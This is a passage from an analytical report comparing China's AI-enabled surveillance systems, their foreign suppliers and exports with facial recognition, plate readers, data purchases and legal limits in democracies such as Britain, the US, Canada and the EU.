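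The threat of terrorism was also real. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, and two months later a bombing at a market in Urumqi killed 39. Officials say there has been no terrorist attack in Xinjiang since the end of 2016. This is probably at least roughly true, because a large attack would be hard to hide even though foreign reporters can't work freely there. But the authorities also detained up to a million people and restricted travel in these years, so nobody can tell how much the IJOP contributed to the absence of attacks. The leaked Aksu list contains little evidence that it found people planning violence.

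The search for missing people is perhaps the government's most persuasive example. In 2021 police found about 11,000 missing or abducted children, some decades after they had disappeared, in a campaign that used DNA and facial recognition. These searches may require large databases and many cameras, but they don't require alerts about journalists. Most of the benefit would remain if a court had to approve each search.

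Officials can also point to public approval, which is probably real but lower than direct surveys suggest. Even sincere support from most of the population wouldn't justify detaining members of a minority for lawful behaviour.

China's government argues that each state has the right to set its own rules and put security and development first. This argument has some merit, since China never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and even democracies disagree about facial recognition. It is much weaker where China has ratified a treaty, such as the convention against racial discrimination. It also does not justify breaches of China's own privacy law, which limits police use of personal data to what their duties require.

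## How surveillance technology enters and leaves China

Chinese law puts few limits on what the police may buy, and until about 2019 they bought much of their computing equipment from American companies. Chinese firms have since replaced some of these suppliers and now export whole surveillance systems.

### What foreign companies supplied

*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, is the fullest account. It draws on leaked emails from a Chinese surveillance company, classified government blueprints, procurement records and more than 100 interviews. Kang concludes that American firms "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state. German, Japanese and Korean firms also sold equipment, but much less.

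The most serious finding Kang reports is that software based on an IBM product powered the IJOP in Xinjiang. In 2011 IBM acquired i2, police software for analysing links between people, and licensed a Shanghai company called Landasoft to sell it to Chinese police. Landasoft later made its own version. "The platform is developed based on i2," one of its project managers wrote in an email. According to other evidence, the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group built the IJOP, so Landasoft probably supplied one part of it.

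| Product | What Kang reports | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's i2 software | Chinese agents sold it to police, including in Xinjiang | IBM has no record of a sale to Xinjiang's police and cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 |
| Nvidia and Intel chips | China's three biggest surveillance companies used them to add AI to cameras | Nvidia says it does not work with Chinese police; Intel says it follows export controls |
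| Microsoft software | Xinjiang's police data systems ran partly on it | Microsoft found no evidence that it "knowingly" sold to police for Golden Shield updates |
| Amazon's cloud service | Landasoft opened an account in 2018 | Amazon says Landasoft used it briefly, and not for the Xinjiang software |
| Seagate hard drives | Seagate advertised drives in 2022 to help police "control key persons" | Seagate says it follows all relevant laws |

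The phrase "designed and built" best describes the databases and analysis software of the 2000s and early 2010s. In 2009, for example, IBM worked with the defence contractor Huadi on the second phase of Golden Shield, and Huadi's blueprint listed "Consolidate Communist Party rule" as an aim. The phrase describes cameras less well, because officials in Xinjiang preferred Chinese hardware. Kang's total of billions of dollars covers 25 years of sales to police, other government bodies and surveillance companies. Some of that equipment, such as servers, could equally have been used in a hospital, but the advertisements show that some sellers knew why police wanted it.

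### Sanctions and chip controls

Sales slowed considerably from 2019, when the US government put Hikvision, Dahua, several other AI companies and Xinjiang's police on its Entity List. American firms need a licence to export to anyone on the list.

| US measure | Start | What it restricts | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-control ban | After the 1989 Tiananmen massacre | Police equipment | General-purpose computers and newer technology |
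| Entity List additions | October 2019 | American technology for listed companies and police bodies | Buyers that are not on the list |
| Advanced chip controls | October 2022 | The most powerful AI chips | Smuggling, and the much weaker chips that cameras use |
| Remote-access rule | November 2026 | Advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Too new to judge |

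The sanctions on Hikvision and Dahua were still in force in March 2026, when Fergus Ryan told CIVICUS that governments should enforce them more strictly. They came too late to keep American technology out of police systems. Kang found that in 2025, contracts to maintain older IBM, Dell, HP and Cisco equipment were still common, and procurement records showed that Nvidia and Intel chips remained critical. The sanctions also gave Chinese companies a reason to find other suppliers, such as the Shanghai firm that reportedly makes Hikvision's camera chips.

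The US has both loosened and tightened its rules on the most powerful chips. In 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H20, a chip slowed down to meet earlier limits, in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Twenty former officials and security experts objected that the chips would reach Chinese military and intelligence services. Nvidia replied that it had not designed the H20 for police surveillance. In January 2026 the government made sales of the more powerful H200 possible. The remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, tightened controls again.

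Suppose a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) processes one picture a minute from each of 20 million cameras. If each picture takes 7 trillion calculations, the work would need roughly 50,000 H20s running at 30 percent of their top speed. One picture a second would need about 3 million. Chip controls could therefore limit how closely the state can use large models to watch everyone. They would do much less to stop police from searching stored video or reading posts on a particular topic, which needs far less computing power.

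### Anthropic's warning about 2028

The American AI company Anthropic made the best-known argument for tighter controls in *2028* (2026). The paper points out that authoritarian governments have always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and warns that powerful AI may remove this limit. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese developers are only months behind American ones and the best models "enable automated repression at scale". The Decoder connected this warning to the current upgrade of China's cameras.

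Anthropic has a commercial interest in these controls because it competes with Chinese AI developers for customers and computing power. In the paper's preferred scenario, Chinese firms would have almost no foreign customers outside "a narrow group of autocracies". Anthropic's interest is a reason to check the paper's argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding objects that the paper assumes new AI capabilities will spread almost immediately. His research found that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to spread. He also calls it "a big leap" to conclude that China keeping pace in AI would entrench repression around the world. AI may spread faster than earlier technologies, since Chinese cities and police bureaus were announcing their use of DeepSeek's R1 within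 weeks of its release. Ding's second objection is stronger, because a government that has AI also needs data, police and the desire to repress people.

Anthropic's point about human enforcers fits the evidence that China still relies on millions of informants and local officials. But much of the surveillance Anthropic fears doesn't require the best model. A Chinese model two years behind in 2028 would be about as good as the best models of 2026, which can already sort posts, summarise files and describe video. Chip controls are therefore more likely to delay the most ambitious uses than to prevent automated surveillance.

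### What a safe-city contract contains

Chinese companies usually sell surveillance systems abroad as a "safe city", the name Huawei, the biggest supplier, uses for its systems. Greitens (2020), in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports*, describes the core of these systems as software that combines camera feeds, face and number-plate recognition, criminal records and other government databases, and supports one or more command centres. Some contracts also include technical advice, and several companies, including Western ones, may supply different parts.

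A 2018 agreement with the Philippines shows what a buyer might get. Huawei and a Chinese construction company would install 12,000 cameras and a command centre linking police, fire services, prisons and the emergency number. A Chinese state bank would lend 94 percent of the nearly $400 million cost. That is about $33,000 per camera, so most of the money was presumably for networks, software, buildings and other equipment. The project aimed to cut crime by 15 percent and improve response times by 25 percent. When legislators worried about Chinese access to the data, the interior secretary promised that only Filipinos would handle it.

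Maintenance matters as much as installation, because a buyer whose cameras, software and spare parts come from one supplier can't easily switch. China also trains foreign police, though usually under separate programmes. A team led by the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens collected data on 900 of these programmes in at least 138 countries, according to the Strauss Center's *Chestnut Greitens Releases Report on China’s Foreign Policy Training*. Kardon's *China’s Foreign Police Training* describes both ordinary subjects, such as drug investigations, and training for forces that protect regimes.

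It is unclear how many places have safe-city systems. Huawei claimed in 2018 to have them in over 700 cities across more than 100 countries, while Greitens's team found Chinese platforms in at least 80 countries by 2019. The team's figure excludes cities that only bought cameras, and Huawei has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

### Which governments buy from China, and when

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled the largest known dataset on this trade, mostly from company announcements and news reports. Software identified possible deals and people checked them. The dataset covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had 250 deals and the United States had 215.

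The team then asked whether China sells surveillance AI to less democratic countries more often than it sells them other advanced products, such as robots. In simplified form, they estimated

chance of trade = *a* + *b* × weak + *c* × AI + *d* × (weak × AI) + other factors

where "weak" is 1 for autocracies and weak democracies and 0 for mature democracies, and "AI" is 1 for surveillance AI and 0 for other products. For China, *d* was 0.22. Relative to its other advanced exports, China was thus 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 42 points. For the United States, *d* was close to zero.

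In years with one standard deviation more unrest, autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to make a surveillance deal with China. Mature democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did deals with the United States. The link between unrest and Chinese deals is only borderline statistically significant. The comparison is also within the same calendar year, and a big camera contract can take more than a year to negotiate, so some of the deals may have been under way before the unrest began.

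The tallies also count a small sale to a company and a national camera network as one deal each. The data on other products come from customs records, which include unannounced sales. If Chinese firms publicise their sales to some kinds of country more than to others, part of the apparent bias could come from differences in publicity.

Greitens found that a country's level of democracy had little to do with whether it adopted a Chinese platform. High crime and strategic importance to China both made adoption more likely. This finding conflicts less than it seems to with the study by Beraja and colleagues. In the trade data, autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 Chinese deals each, modestly more than the 1.6 for mature democracies. The bias toward autocracies and weak democracies looks larger after Beraja and colleagues compare surveillance with other exports and adjust for wealth.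 Governments that want to reduce crime and governments that fear protests can also want the same system.

Beraja and colleagues also found that elections became less fair in autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. They don't conclude that the imports caused this, since a government that is tightening control may both import the technology and make elections less fair. Of the 21 heavy importers, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 other countries. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in nine.

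### Did crime fall, or did police watch opponents?

In 2020 Greitens called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance systems abroad "thin to nonexistent". But there is enough public information on Ecuador, Kenya and Uganda to test some of the claims about those effects.

Ecuador, a democracy, began installing a system called ECU-911 in 2011, with equipment from Huawei and the Chinese state company CEIEC. Murders fell from about 15 per 100,000 people that year to 6 in 2017, and officials gave the cameras some of the credit. The cameras may have helped, but they did not prevent the rate from rising above 40 in 2023 as drug gangs fought each other. When reporters from The New York Times visited in 2019, about 30 police officers were checking 800 cameras in the capital. They also found that the footage went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a record of harassing the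 president's opponents. One critic, a retired colonel, had a camera outside his home.

Huawei said that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the areas of Nairobi and Mombasa, Kenya, that its system covered. In 2019, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared this claim with police statistics, which showed a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a rise in Mombasa. By 2017, Nairobi had more reported crime than before the cameras were installed. The statistics are good reason to distrust Huawei's figure, but they don't prove that the system failed, because people may report more crimes when it is easier to call the police.

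Political use is clearest in Uganda, which is not a democracy. After police arrested the opposition candidate Bobi Wine in November 2020, more than 50 people died in protests and the security forces' response. Police arrested over 800 people and said they had used Huawei's cameras, with number-plate and face recognition, to find suspects, some of whom may well have been violent. In 2019, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei technicians helped Ugandan intelligence officers get into Wine's encrypted messages, which Huawei denied. That case involved spyware on a phone, so it is weak evidence of what safe-city cameras do.

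### What comes with the equipment

In all three countries the system mostly served aims that the government already had. Ecuador's intelligence agency was harassing opponents before it had the cameras, and Uganda's police had broken up opposition rallies for years. Atlantic Council's *China’s Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) agrees that buyers have local goals but argues that Chinese promotion still shapes what they adopt. This is plausible, because a cheap loan can let a government build a national network instead of a few hundred cameras, and police may start using watchlists and crowd alarms because the software includes them.

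Foreign buyers of Chinese surveillance systems don't get much of what makes surveillance so powerful in China, such as lists of key persons that every police station must check, or grid workers for every few hundred households. Many buyers also lack a reliable identity register. Local politics can also block some functions. Serbia's government, for example, withdrew bills in 2021 and 2022 that would have given police a legal basis for using face recognition with Belgrade's Huawei cameras.

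China might use the equipment for its own purposes. Under a 2017 law, Chinese companies must cooperate with state intelligence, so Beijing could also get data that a supplier can reach. Malta's project director promised that Huawei would have no direct access, even for technical support. In 2020 Greitens found no systematic public information on how many contracts contain such protections, or on how often anyone had secretly taken data. Ryan told CIVICUS that the Chinese state is spreading software along its Belt and Road trade routes to monitor Tibetans and Uyghurs abroad, but he gave no figures.

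### Hong Kong's SmartView

Hong Kong is the closest test of whether mainland-style surveillance changes in a place with English-style common-law courts. It is part of China but has its own police and privacy law. According to Blick's *À Hong Kong, l’IA scrute les visages dans l’espace public* (2026), the police launched the SmartView camera network in 2024 and activated face recognition on it on 16 November 2026. The software also monitors crowds and reads number plates, according to CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026).

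Hong Kong's network has more than 10,000 cameras, and the police plan to have 60,000 by 2028. That would be about 54 per square kilometre, close to the density of Chicago's government cameras in 2018. The number of cameras therefore would not in itself make Hong Kong resemble the mainland.

Under the police's published rules, Zhao reports, only a small number of trained officers may use face recognition, they need a supervisor's approval each time, and the system logs every use. Police must delete footage within 31 days and face recognition data within 180. These limits are stricter than the mainland's rules, which set no fixed deadline for deleting footage.

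The police statement to Zhao does not define "face recognition data." If the term covers only matches with wanted people, the files could be small. If it covers every face that passes a camera, police could reconstruct half a year of anyone's movements, long after they had deleted the video. Storage would not be an obstacle. If each of 60,000 cameras recorded 2,000 faces a day, the embeddings for 180 days would take about 22 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

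None of the published safeguards involves a judge. But Hong Kong residents, unlike people on the mainland, can ask a court whether scanning everyone's face is a proportionate way to fight crime, because Hong Kong's constitution, the Basic Law, keeps the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in force there. No court is known to have ruled on this yet.

The police also told Zhao that the network is meant to safeguard national security, the area where the courts are weakest. Since 2020 the city's leader, the Chief Executive, has approved the most intrusive covert surveillance in national security cases. In other cases, a judge must approve it. The Chief Executive also chooses which judges may hear national security cases and can issue a certificate, binding on the court, that decides whether an act involves national security. The offences include speech. In 2024 a court sentenced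 a man to 14 months in prison for wearing a T-shirt with a protest slogan. Police could use SmartView to help find such a person within minutes without breaking any published rule.

Police also plan to connect cameras in shopping malls, possibly starting by the end of 2026. They say this complies with the privacy law, which exempts crime prevention and security from some of its requirements. As of 8 November, *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026) had found no public response from the privacy commissioner.

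## Which of these components liberal democracies already use

Most parts of the Chinese system also exist in democracies, though they usually belong to separate agencies and cover fewer people. London's police have used live facial recognition in regular operations since 2020, six years before Hong Kong switched it on across its camera network. American police can search number-plate records from thousands of towns, US immigration officials read visa applicants' social media, and banks in every large democracy report suspicious customers to the state.

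### Faces on British streets

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, usually park a van with cameras on a busy street and put up signs. The software compares each face with a watchlist and deletes it at once if there is no match. If there is a match, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

Britain publishes results that China doesn't. The figures below come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, and Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

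| Operation | Faces scanned | Arrests | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 962 | 10 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 173 | 1 |
| Trial by London's rail police, 2026 | Over 500,000 | None directly | 1 |

London's ten false alerts in 3 million faces amount to a rate of one in 300,000. The invented city in the section on cameras had a rate of one in 10,000, and at least half of its alerts were wrong. In London, roughly 99 percent of alerts must have been right, since 962 of them led to arrests. Officers stopped six of the ten people the software wrongly flagged, each for less than five minutes, and arrested none of the ten. With a strict threshold, the base-rate problem is manageable even when very few passers-by are on the list.

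The software also misses people, and police can't measure how many during street operations. University of Cambridge researchers tested the system used by police in Essex, east of London, by having 188 actors walk past the cameras. The system recognised only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

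Many of the 962 arrests were for serious offences, with over a quarter involving violence against women and girls. One man arrested had been avoiding the courts for nearly ten years. In Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), Mark Rowley, who heads the force, argues that policing will fail if it can't keep up with criminals' use of technology. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) notes that his force is also short of money.

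The evidence on crime itself is weaker. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that crime in the Croydon area was 10.5 percent lower during the pilot than a year earlier. But police chose Croydon partly because it had a lot of crime, and crime often falls anyway in places chosen after a bad year. The Home Office gives no figure for a similar area without cameras.

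The rail trial cost £320,000, or about 64 pence per face scanned. In 2025 the Met made 1,010 arrests from 3.5 million faces, according to SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. At that rate the rail police would have made about 144 arrests. Both operations had very few false alerts, so the difference in arrest rates is probably due to who was on the watchlists and who passes through stations, not the software.

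British watchlists also include people who are not wanted for anything. At the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaking their conditions; the other 79 had apparently done nothing wrong that day. This is the British practice that most resembles China's monitoring of key persons. The big difference is that people get onto the sex offenders' register through a conviction or caution, whereas Chinese police can designate someone a key person for petitioning too often.

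### Who gets flagged

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The second claim is hard to accept without seeing the calculation. Black people make up about 13.5 percent of London's population, and even if they had been 40 percent of the people scanned, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten only about one time in 80. The software may not be at fault, though, because if a watchlist contains many Black faces, Black passers-by have more chances of resembling someone on it.

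In the Essex results, the software was significantly more likely to recognise Black people who really were on the watchlist. A wanted Black man therefore had a higher chance of arrest than a wanted white man walking past the same van. This does not directly harm innocent people, but it means the law is enforced more heavily against Black people. A separate test by the National Physical Laboratory found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

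Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) says that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. This is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge report, as Wilding and Booth quote it. Four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the actors, and the researchers thought this "unlikely to be due to chance alone", though six cases are too few to settle whether false identification was disproportionate.

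Essex stopped using the cameras while it looked into the findings, then decided to resume with a threshold of 55. The National Physical Laboratory estimated that a threshold of 51 would raise identifications by 1.7 percent. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser, whom Essex had asked to interpret the results, said this gain was not necessarily worth the extra false alarms. No Chinese police force is known to have published a decision like this.

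Searches of recorded images get less attention and may do more harm. Police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, because retrospective facial recognition software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. In December 2025 the data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about bias in the algorithm that forces across the country used for such searches. The Home Office says a replacement without this bias will be available in 2027.

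### From vans to fixed cameras

At least 13 British police forces had used live facial recognition by early 2026, and the government planned to have 50 vans available across England and Wales. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) scheduled their first deployment for 25 November in Bath, with equipment borrowed from South Wales. The surveillance news digest *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (Crow's Nest, 2026) reports that permanent cameras are due in December on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street. It also reports that French police are using footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters.

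Fixed cameras are harder to avoid than vans. A van comes for an afternoon, and someone who objects can take another street, but people who work on Oxford Street will pass the fixed cameras every day. The software still deletes the faces of people who don't match, so it builds no record of their movements. But that depends on a setting and a policy, and changing those is much easier than building a network of cameras.

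### American number-plate networks

Flock Safety, a private company, supplies plate-reading cameras to police, businesses and homeowners' associations. The cameras check plates against lists of stolen or wanted vehicles and record what each car looks like. Customers can let other police forces search their records, so an officer in one town can follow a car through hundreds of other towns.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that over 6,000 American cities have these cameras. In the West, this is probably the closest equivalent to a Chinese system in coverage.

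Plate readers are useful for finding a particular car after a kidnapping or a hit-and-run, but it is less clear that they reduce crime. In 2011 the criminologist Cynthia Lum and her colleagues published a randomised experiment in two Virginia jurisdictions and found no clear fall in crime where patrols used readers. Those patrols had only a few readers mounted on cars, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a dense fixed network.

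A correct license plate match can still lead police to the wrong vehicle. In 2020 police in Aurora, Colorado, pointed guns at a Black woman and four girls because their car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from another state. The city later paid the family $1.9 million, a remedy that a family in Xinjiang would not have had.

Officers must record why they search Flock's network, but Sania and colleagues found that many entries are too vague for an auditor to check. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had used cameras nationwide to search for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Local officers have also run searches on behalf of federal immigration agents who had no direct access, which gets around state laws against sharing the data.

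Towns can refuse the cameras, though. Crow's Nest's *Southampton police deploy facial recognition* (2026) reports that the council of Two Rivers, Wisconsin, voted unanimously to end its contract, and that Taylor, Texas, also ended its contract. Crow's Nest's *UK police deployed live facial recognition* (2026) reports that police in Plymouth unplugged the cameras after the council voted to stop using them. No Chinese county council could do this against the wishes of the police. But cameras in the next town still record drivers from Two Rivers, and campaigning against the cameras may carry some risk, since an intelligence-sharing centre in Orange County told police to monitor people who opposed Flock.

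### Reading visa applicants' posts

Since 2019 the US State Department has required almost all visa applicants to list their social media accounts, a rule it estimated would affect nearly 15 million people a year. In March 2025 Axios reported that the department was using AI to look for visa holders who seemed to support Hamas. In June the department told foreign students to make their profiles public so that officials could read them.

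Officials have a serious reason to screen visa applicants. In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The wife had entered on a fiancée visa after expressing support for jihad in private messages to her future husband, which a check of public posts would have missed. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the department had no good way of measuring whether its pilot programmes for screening social media worked.

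A senior immigration investigator testified in a July 2025 court case that analysts had reviewed more than 5,000 names, mostly from Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it accuses of hating Israel, and had written reports on 100 to 200 of them. One report was on Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student who had co-written an article in a student newspaper criticising her university's position on Israel. Agents arrested her on the street, and she spent about six weeks in detention before a judge ordered her release.

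In August 2025 the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year, about 4,000 of them for crimes such as assault and drunk driving, and 200 to 300 for support for terrorism. Most revocations therefore had little to do with opinions, but the smaller group is the relevant one for comparison with China. The government does not order platforms to delete these posts, and American citizens can't lose a visa. But foreigners who want to stay have good reason to keep quiet, and a judge who frees someone like Öztürk can't undo that self-censorship.

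### Bank reports and Canada's frozen accounts

China's bank reporting rules follow the same international standards as other countries' rules, so they differ little from those in liberal democracies. In the 2023 fiscal year, American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions, according to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit. The law bars banks from telling customers about suspicious-activity reports, which makes them as hard to challenge as Chinese ones.

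American tax investigators say that in 87 percent of the cases they recommended for prosecution between 2022 and 2024, the main suspect had a related report on file. That shows the reports are useful for building cases, though not that they started them. But in a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, a median of about 4 percent of suspicious-activity reports had prompted any follow-up from law enforcement.

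Canada went much further in February 2022, after truck drivers and others protesting against Covid rules had blocked central Ottawa for over two weeks and closed several border crossings. The government invoked the Emergencies Act and ordered banks to freeze participants' accounts without a court order, giving the banks legal protection for doing so. Police gave the banks names, and the banks also had to look for participants among their own customers. They froze about 280 accounts, holding roughly C$8 million, for about a week.

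The government wanted people to leave peacefully, and a public inquiry led by the judge Paul Rouleau found in 2023 that the financial measures had probably helped. Rouleau concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal test for an emergency. He also criticised the lack of a clear way for people to get their accounts unfrozen. Some accounts were joint, so spouses who had not protested also lost access to their money.

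In January 2024 the Federal Court ruled that invoking the Act had been unreasonable and that the financial order had violated the right against unreasonable searches. An appeal court upheld the ruling in January 2026.

The Canadian account freezes resemble Henan's red health codes of the same year. In both cases officials used a tool meant for something else against a list of protesters, and they didn't need AI to do it. Canada's cabinet acted under a published order that expired within days, and it lost in court, whereas officials in Zhengzhou acted secretly and, as far as is known, only party and administrative bodies dealt with them. But the Canadian ruling came 23 months after the banks had unfrozen the accounts, too late to help anyone who couldn't pay rent during the freeze.

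### Buying data instead of demanding it

American agencies can buy information that they might otherwise need a warrant to get. For example, a weather app asks for a phone's location, and its maker or an advertising company sells the coordinates with an advertising code that identifies the phone but not its owner. A broker combines data from thousands of apps. An agency with a subscription can draw a box around a building on a map, see which phones were there on a given evening and trace them to their owners' homes. The address usually reveals the owner, so the agency doesn't need an identity number.

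The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that immigration and border agencies were buying phone location data. The data had helped them find a drug tunnel from Mexico that came up inside a closed KFC restaurant in Arizona. In 2023 the Homeland Security inspector general found that three agencies had broken privacy rules when using the data, and that one employee had used it to track colleagues. 404 Media reported in 2025 that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was buying access to phone locations again. California's governor recently vetoed a bill to ban sales of precise location data.

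Brokers also sell names and addresses. *American Dragnet* (2022), a study by Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, estimated that ICE could locate three in four American adults through utility records, because people who move open an electricity account at their new address. The coverage of these records is not far from that of a Chinese household register.

ICE combines its records in software from the American company Palantir, which won a $30 million contract in April 2025 for a platform that helps choose whom to deport and tracks departures. Joining records across agencies has been harder. That year ICE asked the tax authority for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the authority could match only about 47,000 (less than 4 percent). A judge then blocked further sharing. Chinese police could have run the same search using identity numbers, without a judge stopping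 them.

London's police have tried Palantir's software too. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) found gaps in the force's privacy assessment, including on transparency and staff consultation.

### How each part differs from China's

| Component | Coverage | Linkage | Purpose | Ability to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British live facial recognition | Vans and a few fixed sites; Chinese networks aim to cover whole districts | Software deletes non-matches; some Chinese systems add them to a personal file | Wanted or missing people and offenders under court conditions | Courts, an outside regulator and published error counts |
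| American plate readers | Similar in many places | Shared between police forces, but a plate doesn't open hotel or rail records | Mostly crime, some immigration | Councils can end contracts; drivers can sue |
| US visa screening | Mainly foreigners; China monitors everyone | Accounts go into visa files | Security, and in some cases political views | Real inside the US, very weak for applicants abroad |
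| Bank reports and freezes | Similar | Similar within finance | Similar on paper; China adds party policy | Reports are secret in both; democratic courts can review freezes |
| Bought data and police platforms | Large but patchy | Often inferred from addresses, not matched by identity number | Crime and immigration | Weak, because people rarely learn of it |

The regulator in the first row has some influence. It audited five British police forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Democracies differ less from China in their use of bought data and bank reports than most of their citizens probably assume.

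### Six systems in six countries

In June 2026, Sania and colleagues published a comparison of six systems to test whether surveillance technology works differently under different governments. Each system had to use AI, fit a category such as surveillance or predictive policing, and have enough public documentation in English. The selection also had to include different kinds of government.

| System | Where | What it does | Status in the paper |
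|---|---|---|---|
| Flock | United States | Records passing vehicles | Expanding |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Look for people on watchlists | Expanding |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flags welfare applications for possible fraud | Abandoned |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Marks people as suspected militants to attack | Reportedly out of use |
| IJOP | Xinjiang | Combines records and flags people to police | Expanding |
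| Sfera | Moscow | Recognises faces in the metro | Expanding |

The team followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, its public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, launch, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for features that could help a government coerce people, avoid accountability, control information, act against opponents in advance or single out minorities. They also looked for safeguards that exist only for show.

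The researchers had expected the features to vary a lot with the type of government, but found them in democracies and autocracies alike, in different combinations. Moscow introduced Sfera to make paying fares easier, and by 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Israeli analysts were supposed to check each of Lavender's targets, but they spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly confirming that the target was male, according to the investigation the paper relies on.

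The paper's most original argument is that nobody in particular can be held responsible for Flock, because responsibility is spread among the company, the police and thousands of customers. The danger of a centralised system such as the IJOP is instead that nobody outside the executive can stop it. The American towns that have cancelled their Flock contracts show that local control can work, but each town removes only its own cameras.

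The finding that these features appear in all six systems is weaker than it sounds, because the team searched only for features that enable repression and left those that restrain it for later work. Researchers who look for weak safeguards in six controversial systems will very likely find some in each. The comparison also ignores scale, so a vague search log in Ohio and a platform that helped fill detention camps can both count as weak oversight. Lavender is an awkward example of a democratic system, since the people it targeted in Gaza had no vote in Israel. The team relied on public, English-language sources, most of which it examined in July and August 2025, so it missed much of what Chinese and Russian officials write for each other. Even so, it found more technical detail about the IJOP than about Flock, because investigators had taken the IJOP's app apart.

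SlimmeCheck is the paper's best evidence that political institutions still matter. Amsterdam tested the software before relying on it and found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others and performed worse than the existing process. The city let outsiders examine the results, then abandoned the project.

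## Legal limits in democracies and the dispute over importing such systems

Amsterdam chose to give up its fraud-detection software. When officials want to keep a system, someone else must be able to restrain them, which in Europe and the United States usually takes a statute or a court ruling.

| Rule | Where it applies | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act's ban on live biometric identification | The EU's 27 countries | In force since February 2025; Italy has begun live use |
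| *Glukhin v. Russia* | The 46 countries of the Council of Europe | Guides their courts; Russia itself left in 2022 |
| *Bridges* and *Thompson and Carlo* | England and Wales | Both stand; no specific statute yet |
| *Carpenter v. United States* | United States | Stands, but agencies can still buy similar data |

### The European ban on live identification

Police in the EU may not use live facial recognition in places open to the public, except in three situations. The ban also covers software that recognises people at a distance by their voice or walk. It does not cover a gate that checks travellers against their identity cards, or a shop that uses facial recognition to look for shoplifters on its own behalf, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, but other rules do.

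Under the exceptions, police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also act against an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, and look for suspects in listed crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country must first pass a law specifying which exceptions it allows, for which crimes, and who approves each use.

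Suppose police in a country with such a law want to find a murder suspect who may pass through a railway station. They must assess the effects on people's rights, register the system, and get permission from a judge or an independent authority for this particular search, with limits on place and time. If the software raises an alert, two trained people must each confirm the match before anyone acts on it. In an emergency, police can start first and request permission within 24 hours. Under the European Commission's *Recital 35*, if permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data.

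London's operations would hardly fit these rules. The Metropolitan Police check every passer-by against a long watchlist without a judge's approval, and the list can include sex offenders who are complying with their conditions.

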